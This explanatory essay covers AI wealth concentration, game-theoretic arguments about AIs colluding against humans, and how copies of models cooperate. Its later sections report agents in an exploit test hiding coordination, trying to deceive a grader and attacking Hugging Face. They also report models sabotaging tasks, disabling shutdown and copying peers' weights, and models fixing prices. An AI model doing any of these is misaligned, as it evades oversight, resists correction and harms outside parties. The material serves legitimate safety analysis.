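Drago and Laine doubt that the Gulf's example would help people under a dictatorship with advanced AI. A ruler who shares because he fears a revolt can return to repression later, and AI might let him detect almost any threat. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has tried to diversify and has reformed its treatment of women at the same time. A government that lived on AI would have less reason to diversify, because AI would not run out as oil does.

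However, AI may be harder to tax than oil. An oil field stays where it is, so a government can tax it heavily. Owners of AI could build their next data centre in another country, so a government that wanted to keep them might collect far less than an oil state does.

### Reasons to expect sharing

People may want other people to do some work even when AI can do it well. Many parents would prefer a human teacher, and audiences might pay to see human performers. If enough of this work remained, labour would keep a significant share of income. Drago and Laine answer that parents can't hire a teacher without an income, and a government that no longer needs educated workers may not pay for one. These jobs would then depend on what the owners of AI chose to buy.

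Share ownership could spread some of the gains automatically. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, so 58% owned some, directly or through funds. A family with $20,000 in an index fund would have $2 million if the fund grew a hundredfold, even if a few people became far richer. This would do nothing for families without shares, and a family that sold its shares in an emergency might never be able to replace them. Spreading the gains this way also requires governments to keep protecting small shareholders' property.

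Elections offer the broadest protection, because people can vote without having jobs or savings. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now limit taxes partly to encourage hard work and enterprise, and that reason would disappear if AI provided both. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But owners could move their investments to countries with lower taxes, so governments would have to cooperate.

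Wealthy owners could also undermine elections from within. In another model by Acemoglu, an elite spends money on lobbying, bribery or force to offset the power that citizens get from voting. In the basic version, it spends just enough extra under democracy to have the same chance of getting its way as under dictatorship. The elite spends the most when it is small and has a lot to gain, as would be true of a few owners of superintelligence. But the result changes if democracy limits what the elite's money can buy, so rules on campaign finance and corruption could matter a great deal.

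Trammell and Patel also suggest that people who are no longer needed for production could still have power if they were able to destroy things. Advanced AI might put dangerous weapons within many people's reach, and owners might share to keep the peace. They hope society can find a safer way to spread power, much as people can go to the gym once work no longer keeps them fit. A welfare state based on people's power to destroy would be frightening, and automated policing might take that power away.

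Finally, sharing might cost the owners so little that ordinary kindness would be enough to keep them doing it. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, 1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. If an owner earned 20% a year on her wealth and gave away 1% of that income, her wealth would grow by 19.8% a year. After a century she would be only about 15% poorer than if she had given nothing, so competition from less generous owners would hardly force her to stop. But the recipients would need land, food and energy, and if AI businesses had bid up their prices, the same 1% would buy much less.

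## Why might AI systems ally with one another and not with humans?

The wealthy owners described so far are people, who might keep sharing out of kindness or habit. AI systems with their own goals could end up holding the wealth instead. Some people hope that these systems would disagree with one another as much as with us, so that we could have one AI check another's work and reward any system that reported a plot. This won't work if AIs can make deals with one another that people can't join.

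### The case for an alliance of AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects such deals. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and argues that they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. A superintelligence could study another's code, work out what it would do, and rely on its promises. People couldn't reason reliably about code that complex, so they couldn't take part.

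Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines for us and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs for safety. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. The checker can verify this commitment and approve the designs. In Yudkowsky's simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. The checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between the two of them, but human inspectors can't.

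AIs might also conspire without reading each other's code, because they can talk to each other more easily than to us. A village trying to play two invading armies against each other would face a similar problem if it saw each general once a month while the generals' envoys met every day. Each army would soon learn what the villagers had offered the other and could make the other a better offer. AIs could exchange thousands of messages in the time an official takes to read one, and could hide them in ordinary text. History supports this argument only in part. European empires often fought one another in North America, and some Native American nations did well for a time by choosing the right ally, though few kept their land.

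AIs could go further and merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies merge, they no longer have to bargain with each other and enforce contracts, but the managers of the new company may not do what its owners want. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai also thought that any society of AIs might keep merging until only one was left.

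The AIs would still have to agree on the weights. Suppose the merged AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, and both take the same resources to make. If each extra paperclip or staple is as valuable as the last one of its kind, the merged AI will make only paperclips. If the value of each product rises with the square root of the resources spent on it, paperclips get w²/(w² + (1 − w)²) of the resources, where w is their weight. With w = 0.6, that is about 69%. A small change in the weights can therefore greatly change how the resources are divided, so the weaker AI might insist on a fixed share instead.

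*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a merger of this kind. In one of its two endings, the United States and China have built up huge arsenals with the help of AI and are close to war. Their AIs help negotiate a peace treaty, but actually make a deal with each other and create a joint system, Consensus-1, to serve their own goals. The robot economy grows until it needs the land that people live on, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

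Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they describe it as one of many possible futures. It illustrates how a deal between AIs might look to the governments that thought they were making peace, but it isn't evidence that AIs would make such a deal. In the other ending, the American developer restricts the shared memory that copies of its AI use to coordinate. It then discovers that the AI has been trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, and shuts the AI down.

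### How two programs can trust each other

Yudkowsky's argument relies on AIs being able to trust promises they can read in each other's code. Game theorists have shown how this can work for simple programs. In the earlier example, the companies Alder and Birch each get 6 if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, so both race when they play only once.

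Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having each player submit a computer program that makes the choice. Each program can read the other's text before it decides. Suppose Alder submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, pace. Otherwise, race.*

The rest follows in three steps:

1. If Birch submits the same program, each program sees that the texts match. Both pace, and each company gets 6.
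2. If Birch submits anything else, Alder's program sees the difference and races. Birch then gets 2 if its own program races and nothing if it paces.
3. Birch therefore can't do better than submit the same program, and neither can Alder. The two programs are in equilibrium.

The companies cooperate even though they play only once and no court will enforce their agreement. Each program's text works as a promise that the other side can check before acting.

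Tennenholtz proves a more general result for any number of players. Let vᵢ be the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i when she responds as well as she can. In symbols,

vᵢ = min max uᵢ,

where uᵢ is her payoff, the others choose their strategies to make the maximum as small as possible, and she chooses hers to reach it. The players can then achieve any outcome that their strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least vᵢ. They all submit the same program, which lists what each should do and how to punish anyone who submits something different.

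In the game between Alder and Birch, vᵢ is 2 for each company, and many unequal deals are possible. For example, Alder could always pace while Birch paced with probability 0.6 and raced otherwise. Alder would get 3.6 on average and Birch 7.6, and neither could gain by changing its program. So the theorem explains how players can keep an agreement but not which one they will choose. It also doesn't guarantee a weak player any of the gains. If the others can hold humanity to a payoff of zero, an agreement that leaves humanity with nothing can be an equilibrium.

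Tennenholtz's example is also fragile, since one extra space in either program would make both race. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for a mathematical proof of how the other will behave. One of them paces only if it can prove, within a fixed number of characters, that the other program will pace, so it can't be exploited.

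When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, breaks the deadlock. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs pace. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and pace, which makes P true. The system can prove this conditional statement, so by the theorem it can prove P, and both programs find the proof and pace.

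Now suppose each program paces unless it can prove that the other will race. These programs look more trusting, but by the same reasoning they race when they meet. If such a program can consider only proofs of up to 10 characters, it will pace even against an opponent that always races, because the proof that the opponent will race is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and race. Critch and colleagues conclude that even single games between programs like these remain counterintuitive and poorly understood.

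A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, so *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) has each one cooperate without simulating the other in a small fraction of cases, which eventually ends the loop. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

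### Why the alliance might fail

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, while a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Yudkowsky himself calls these models inscrutable. A superintelligence might understand them far better than we do and still be unable to prove how another superintelligence will behave in a situation new to both, because there may be no short proof.

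Reading the other model wouldn't be enough either. Tennenholtz assumes that the program each player shows is the one that runs. An AI in Virginia that received a copy of a model from Beijing would also need to know that Beijing was running that model, with no hidden instructions, and wouldn't retrain it next week. To verify this, it would probably need trusted hardware or inspectors, just as rival governments do.

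Two AIs could avoid some of this by merging into a new system, since both could watch it being built in a place they controlled jointly. But they would have to know how to give the new system exactly the goals they had agreed on. Human developers haven't solved this problem, and an AI that couldn't solve it either would risk handing all its resources to a system with different goals. Current AIs can't merge in this way. If their ability to coordinate improves gradually, people may see smaller alliances before AIs can form one large enough to take over.

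Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion among AIs is fragile. He thinks developers can readily prevent it by using many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, and by limiting what they remember and whom they can contact. Some systems would look for faults in the others' work, so a successful plot would have to include every system whose honest answer could expose it. A system that checks the design of a bridge and then forgets the job also has little opportunity to negotiate with anyone, and may not know whether the bridge is real.

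A large conspiracy could unravel if each member doubts the others even slightly. Suppose 20 AIs could seize something worth 100 and share it equally, so each would get 5. The plot fails if any of them reports it, and people pay 2 to an AI that does. If an AI thinks each of the other 19 has a 1% chance of reporting, joining is worth 5 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 4.1, so it joins. If it thinks the chance is 5%, joining is worth only about 1.9, so it reports the plot.

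However, a prize of 1,000 instead of 100 would make joining worth almost 19 even with the higher chance of betrayal. The AIs would also have to believe that people would give them the reward, and people would have to tell honest reports from false ones. The calculation also assumes that the AIs decide independently, but twenty copies of one model might all decide the same way and could predict this without communicating. Drexler's safeguards therefore need systems that really are different. The market may not provide that variety, because developers train their models on similar data and customers often want systems with long memories that can work with one another.

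In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein also recommends a wide range of AI designs, which he hopes would make it hard for AIs to coordinate. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of 20. The mob could easily overpower him, but only if its members can agree to rush him together.

AIs that could trust each other completely might still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose one deal gives them 9 and 3, and another gives each 5. An AI that wants the largest total will insist on the first, while one that wants equality will insist on the second. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem, because both positions are reasonable. An AI may also have committed to rejecting offers it considers unfair, so that others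 can't exploit it. The AIs could try to agree on a rule for choosing between deals, but each rule would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule as well.

AI systems might also disagree about the facts. If one AI thinks its threat is believable and the other thinks it is a bluff, they can end up in a war neither wanted. The risk is greatest for systems built independently by different companies, since each will have learned to bargain with partners like itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to people from different cultures playing the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to share some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Western students typically offered 42 to 48% of the money, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%.

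Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), researchers associated with Google DeepMind, also doubt that capable systems will automatically cooperate. In *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, they observe that developers usually train an AI as though the world around it stayed the same. Once many AIs are in use, they change the world and react to one another, so what each learned in training becomes less reliable. This argument applies to how AI is developed today, and companies could start training their systems together.

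We may not be much safer if AIs fail to agree, because a war between superintelligences could kill everyone, whichever side won. To prevent such a war, developers could give their systems compatible ways of bargaining or build one system jointly, but to prevent collusion, they would want their systems to be as different as possible.

### Making peace pay

Even AIs that can cooperate with one another might prefer trading with people to attacking them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein examine this choice for a single AI that is about as powerful as humanity and whose goals conflict with ours. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down or retraining it to want something else. The first number in each cell is humanity's payoff.

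| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **People stay peaceful** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would rather have peace than war, but each does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. An AI that can keep its earnings has a reason to work for people, and both sides lose the benefits of future trade if they fight. If an AI had no such rights, people could take back whatever they had paid it, so it would have little to gain from a deal.

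Suppose trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace, making it 5,500. Attacking a peaceful partner brings only 5,000, so peace is now stable if both sides expect it. War is also stable, because each side does better by fighting back if the other attacks. If a player thinks the other will attack with probability p, staying peaceful is worth 5,500(1 − p) and attacking is worth 5,000(1 − p) + 1,000p. Peace is better only if p is below one third. Legal rights can therefore make peace possible, but the two sides also need some trust, which they might build by starting with small contracts.

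In his later paper, Goldstein argues that that trust may be hard to find because people and AIs could easily disagree about who would win a war. If both sides are overconfident, no deal may satisfy them both.

Such disagreements are likely because test scores don't show how well an AI would fight, and there has never been a war between people and AIs. Either side might bluff. People might also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so see no reason to bargain with them.

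AIs would also probably be getting stronger, which might lead people to attack early, as in James Fearon's account of war between rival states. A compromise could itself change the balance of power, by weakening an AI that accepts an off-switch or strengthening one that people allow to improve itself. Trade also strengthens an AI that can keep its earnings, because it can spend them on more computing power.

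A war between humans and AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. He also suggests that people publish a list matching each human city with a group of AI computers they would destroy in retaliation for an attack on that city. His other proposals include limiting how fast AI improves and letting AIs take part in democratic politics. Some of these proposals would give AIs more power in the hope that they would have less reason to seize it, which is a serious risk if that hope is wrong.

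Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. He compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to bargain with the ants.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

Some economists expect people to be able to trade even with an AI that is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 20 meals in an hour, while a person can make 1 chip or 2 meals. The AI gives up 5 chips for each meal it cooks, but the person gives up only half a chip. If the person sells the AI a meal for 2 chips, both gain. This is the argument from comparative advantage, and it still works if the AI becomes a thousand times faster at both tasks.

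Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than stealing. A person needs land, water and energy to produce a meal, and an AI might profit more from taking those resources and using them itself than from trading for the meal.

Let V be the value to the AI of continued trade with people, C the cost to it of a conflict, and S the value of what it could seize. Peace brings it V, and an attack brings it S − C. Peace therefore pays if

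V + C > S.

Suppose an early AI gets 5 from trade, would lose 20 by fighting, and could seize resources worth 10. Since 5 + 20 is more than 10, it does better to keep the peace. A later AI has robots that can do nearly all human work and weapons that people can't resist. It now gets only 0.5 from trade and would lose only 1 by fighting, but better technology has made the resources it could seize worth 50. Since 0.5 + 1 is far less than 50, it does better to attack.

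People could try to avoid a fight by giving the later AI some of their resources. They would have to give up at least 48.5 of the 50, leaving them at most 1.5, the sum of V and C. So the most that people can keep from a purely selfish AI is what they are worth to it as trading partners plus the damage they could do in a fight. If S were enormous, even 3% of it might support everyone in comfort. An AI that cared about people at all might leave them more.

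Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. He models a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants the zinc they own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by letting the AI keep the zinc, the AI will trade. He then removes people's advantages one at a time.

If people can't punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI, it will limit what it takes so that they don't leave. If they can't leave but the AI is patient, it will tax them instead of ruining them. Even if the AI has no lasting interest in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it might have to pay in advance. People do worse with each advantage they lose, but Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that can't be punished and thinks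 only of the short term, and people who can't leave.

His argument depends on people producing something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year and a patient AI takes 60 in tax. If it values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff today, this income is worth 600. If it could instead seize everything people own and sell it for 250, it would prefer to keep taxing them. But if robots could use the same land to produce 100 a year after costs, the AI could keep it all, which would be worth 1,000. It would then replace the people unless a conflict cost more than 400. In this case, patience makes the AI more dangerous, because it is more willing to accept the losses of a war today in return for a larger income later.

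The protection people get from being able to leave also depends on the AIs not colluding. If the rival AIs have merged or agreed not to accept refugees, people have nowhere else to go.

Shared laws might protect people who have nothing to sell. The economist Robin Hanson has compared humanity's future to retirement in a foreign country, where you need your neighbours to respect your savings even if they have no use for your skills. If AIs used the same property laws with one another as with us, they might hesitate to rob us because that would make their own property less safe. Dai disagrees in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that AIs that can merge don't need courts to keep the peace among themselves and so have no reason to preserve ours. Hanson's hope is therefore more plausible if AIs find it hard to verify one another's intentions.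 Even then, they might write laws that protect only AIs, as human societies have often done for some people and not others.

### Alliances with some of the humans

In a world with several powerful AIs, some might share human goals at least in part and join people against the rest. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that such a world is likely to be safer for humanity than one with a single powerful AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical world with several powerful AIs, in which the leading company has two rivals only a month behind.

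In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, even selfish AIs might sometimes want people as allies. Suppose two AIs have power 4 and 5 and humanity has 3. As in the earlier example, all three stay, because the weaker AI knows that if the two AIs got rid of humanity, the stronger one would expel it next. The weaker AI therefore has a reason to protect people as long as they are strong enough to protect it in return.

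The arrangement fails if humanity's power falls below 1, because the stronger AI then has more than half of the total and can expel everyone else. It also fails if the AIs can make binding promises, because they could merge into a single system with power 9 and expel humanity. The weaker AI would then have nothing to fear from the stronger one. Humanity's place in the coalition could therefore depend on whether AIs can bind themselves to one another.

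AIs might also ally with some people against others. An AI without robots would need people who could give it computing power, legal protection or access to weapons. A government losing the race to a rival, or a president about to lose an election, might be tempted by its help. The AI could approach several such people at once and choose whoever asked for the least. Its human partners would have a share of power for as long as it needed them. But they would find its promises harder to check than another AI would, and they would have little to threaten it with once it had robots.

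People could try to win AIs over before the AIs ally with one another. Goldstein suggests giving each AI some legal rights within an existing country and a strong national identity, so that it would feel closer to its fellow citizens than to foreign AIs. This could make a worldwide alliance of AIs less likely, but it would also give each government a loyal AI to use against other countries or its own opponents.

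Developers could also insist on keeping the power to shut down or change their systems. Dai points out that an AI controlled this way seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't, because its human controllers could later change what the merged system did. Control would make it harder for AIs to unite against people. But if merging gave AIs a large advantage, the controlled ones would fall behind, and their developers would be under pressure to give up control.

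## What have AI systems done together so far?

The theory of alliances among AIs is mostly about superintelligence. Today's systems are weaker, but they have already worked together in ways their developers didn't intend. The largest known case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a running copy of a model that can take actions, such as executing commands on a computer. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.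 About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators couldn't have read all the transcripts in that time, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made errors, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them about what other agents had done.

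The trouble started with tasks agents couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on a message board the agents shared. On July 8 an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages they all used, so it left a note there asking for ideas. One agent that joined in reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

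The agents had worked out how to produce any flag without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. This belief soon gave them a shared aim of deceiving the grader, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

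### Leaders, volunteers and dissenters

The morning after the board appeared, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the new agent became a coordinator, though nobody had put it in charge. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Its advantages seem to have been the notes, the time it had left, and other agents' willingness to do what they were asked.

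The agents also developed rules. One agent could "own" a piece of shared work, and others could post HOLD or VETO to stop a plan. Agents often followed these rules, but one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the sender will keep a promise, so it provides a much weaker basis for trust than in Tennenholtz's theorem, where each program can read what the other will do.

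Some agents took risks for the group. Some experiments to learn about the grader could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One recruit reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay, but apparently agreed to go ahead after another agent urged it to honour its commitment because the results would save hundreds.

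The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they hadn't earned. One judged that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, 25 as following an assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Still, the figures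 suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help them pass the test, and that loyalty was a weaker motive.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others objected to particular tactics. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. But doubts rarely lasted. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline.

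None of the agents is known to have alerted a human, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AIs will report one another's plots. If 1,200 agents had each decided independently, the absence of any report would imply that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting. However, the agents influenced one another, and OpenAI had offered them neither a reward for raising the alarm nor an obvious way to do it. They also seem to have been hiding from automated checks much more than from people, so they may not have thought they were plotting against humans.

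### Can copies of one model form a coalition?

Like members of a coalition, the agents acted together, though their interests weren't identical. Each had its own task, budget and score, so an agent could lose its only chance of passing by volunteering for an experiment that helped the group. They argued, broke one another's rules and occasionally traded favours.

But the agents had almost nothing to divide. Ana, Ben and Carla had to split 90 dollars, so whatever one took was lost to the others. An agent that shares a discovery still has it, and one agent can pass the test without stopping another from passing. The investigators noticed no agents that relied on others' work without contributing, but cooperation is easier when agents lose so little by sharing.

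Most of the agents were copies of the same model. They had the same training, tended to reason alike, and often understood messages too terse for an outsider to follow. Their cooperation may have been more like one person working in a thousand places than a deal among a thousand people. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves quickly, but weak evidence that AIs with conflicting goals could agree on how to divide the world.

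The incident bears on Eric Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and had given them many different tasks, but these measures weren't enough. Drexler also recommends using systems with different training, which the incident barely tested because both models came from the same developer.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models from rival American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model received a task and information about its past dealings with a "peer", another model that faced shutdown. In one role, the model was a critic and had to grade the peer's work.

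All eight models sometimes protected the peer at the expense of their task. They introduced errors into their answers, disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy the peer's weights to another computer. Some critics inflated the marks only when they thought nobody was watching. The highest rate of protection was 99%, in a condition that favoured protection, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. A peer's presence also made them resist their own shutdown more strongly.

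Dawn Song, who led the research, said that peer preservation, in which AI models protect other models, "was not mentioned in the prompt at all", according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The models learned about their relationships with other models from documents they came across while working.

A replication posted on LessWrong, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same behaviour in five of the eight models. It also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might be fired, and found no significant difference in how the models behaved. That makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation, because a model loyal to other AIs in particular should have done less for the human. The test could have missed a small difference, but probably not a strong preference for other AIs.

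The replication also compared Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. Larger models generally protected their peers less, although the decline wasn't steady. These results cover only one family of models, but they don't support the idea that AIs become more loyal to one another as they become more capable.

### Buyers and sellers

AI systems could also favour one another unintentionally. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models to choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently leaned towards the item described by a language model.

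Thirteen human research assistants who made similar choices showed a weaker preference for the AI's descriptions, which suggests that those descriptions weren't simply better. That is a small comparison group, though, and the models may just favor a familiar style. Either way, if customers let AI assistants do their shopping, a craftsman who wrote his own advertisements could lose sales to competitors who used AI, even though nobody planned to exclude him.

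Price collusion is closer to a coalition, because sellers gain at their customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete on price for 300 rounds. They gave each copy past prices and its own sales, and told it to maximise its long-run profit. The copies couldn't communicate and the instructions didn't mention collusion, but prices still settled above the competitive level.

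The sellers' written plans often showed concern about starting a price war. The same logic can keep Alder and Birch from racing. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included the fact that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

Later experiments allowed sellers to talk. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found that communication made collusion more likely and that some models were more inclined to collude than others. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had persuaded competing models to fix prices. Human managers under similar pressure have formed many cartels, so the result may show only that a model can pursue profit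 as ruthlessly as a person.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

AIs have also betrayed one another in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Players need allies to win, but promises aren't binding. In 2022 Meta entered a system called Cicero in an anonymous online league, where it played 40 games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. An AI could therefore already form useful alliances with people in 2022, at least within a game.

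In 2025, the media company Every ran games of Diplomacy in which language models played all seven powers. In one, OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. Then o3 eliminated Claude and won.

When only one of them could win, these models treated each other much as human players do. This is a useful counterexample to the idea that AIs will naturally side with one another, though one game is weak evidence and Diplomacy rewards treachery.

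### Language models playing governments

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to stand in for real governments, companies and other organisations affected by AI policy. Each agent was based on its organisation's public record, such as votes, lobbying disclosures and company filings. An agent could propose joint action to a named partner, stating what it offered and what it wanted in return. A proposal counted as reciprocated if the partner, without seeing it, had also proposed working together.

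In one set of simulations, agents made 74 proposals concerning 15 laws and policies. Fourteen were reciprocated, producing seven coalitions. Agents approached China most often, seven times. In one coalition, Nvidia and Microsoft each offered to work with the other on a US government programme that gives researchers computing power. In reality, the two companies committed $30 million and $20 million separately to the programme, not to each other.

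In another set, 13 agents formed 77 committed coalitions, none of which included members from both the US and Chinese blocs. When the researchers told the agents to seek partners in the other bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction and regard staying within a bloc as a strong default that the agents can easily drop.

If a ministry used an AI system to look for partners, the system might overlook a promising deal with a rival because its evidence and training made the two sides look like natural opponents. One sentence of instruction from an official could change that, so whoever wrote the instructions would have a large influence on which alliances the system considered, perhaps without realising it.

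We can't infer from this result whether the real United States and China will cooperate. The agents had nothing to lose, and their records left out most private negotiations, where rival governments would probably explore an unpopular deal. The real governments' dialogue on AI is more contact than one would expect from the default simulations, though it isn't a coalition.

Negotiation can also make a simulation less realistic. In an example based on the 2022 US controls on chip exports, the agent playing the US government initially supported extending the limits to the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules. An agent playing the American chipmakers persuaded it to take a milder approach. The real government restricted those chips in October 2023, so the agent's initial position was closer to what happened than its negotiated one.

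A single model that saw all the evidence was better at predicting whom a policy would help or harm than separate agents that each played one party. The single model scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the separate agents scored 0.65 without communicating and 0.70 after three rounds of communication.

The agents in GPS-Bench were playing governments and companies, so we can infer little from their choices about what they would do for themselves. The absence of coalitions that included both US and Chinese players is therefore no evidence against the kind of secret deal between AIs imagined in *AI 2027*.

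### Why they cooperate

Training is the best-supported explanation for the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the main model for persistence and collaboration among agents. OpenAI had given agents an official tool for working together on some tasks. It believes the habit spread to tasks where the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced it. During one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

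Other developers have similar reasons to encourage collaboration. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called collaboration a trend in the AI industry and said he was "not so surprised" by what the agents did, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Hugging Face's site has spaces where people can send their agents to work with others.

The pricing experiments and GPS-Bench show that instructions also matter. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But instructions can't explain everything, because nobody had told the agents to contact one another or the models to protect their peers.

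Models may also imitate the people whose writing they learned from. Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that models may have absorbed human instincts about loyalty and survival, or that safety training may have taught them to treat deleting a peer as harmful. Either would explain why the models protected a human employee about as readily as another AI.

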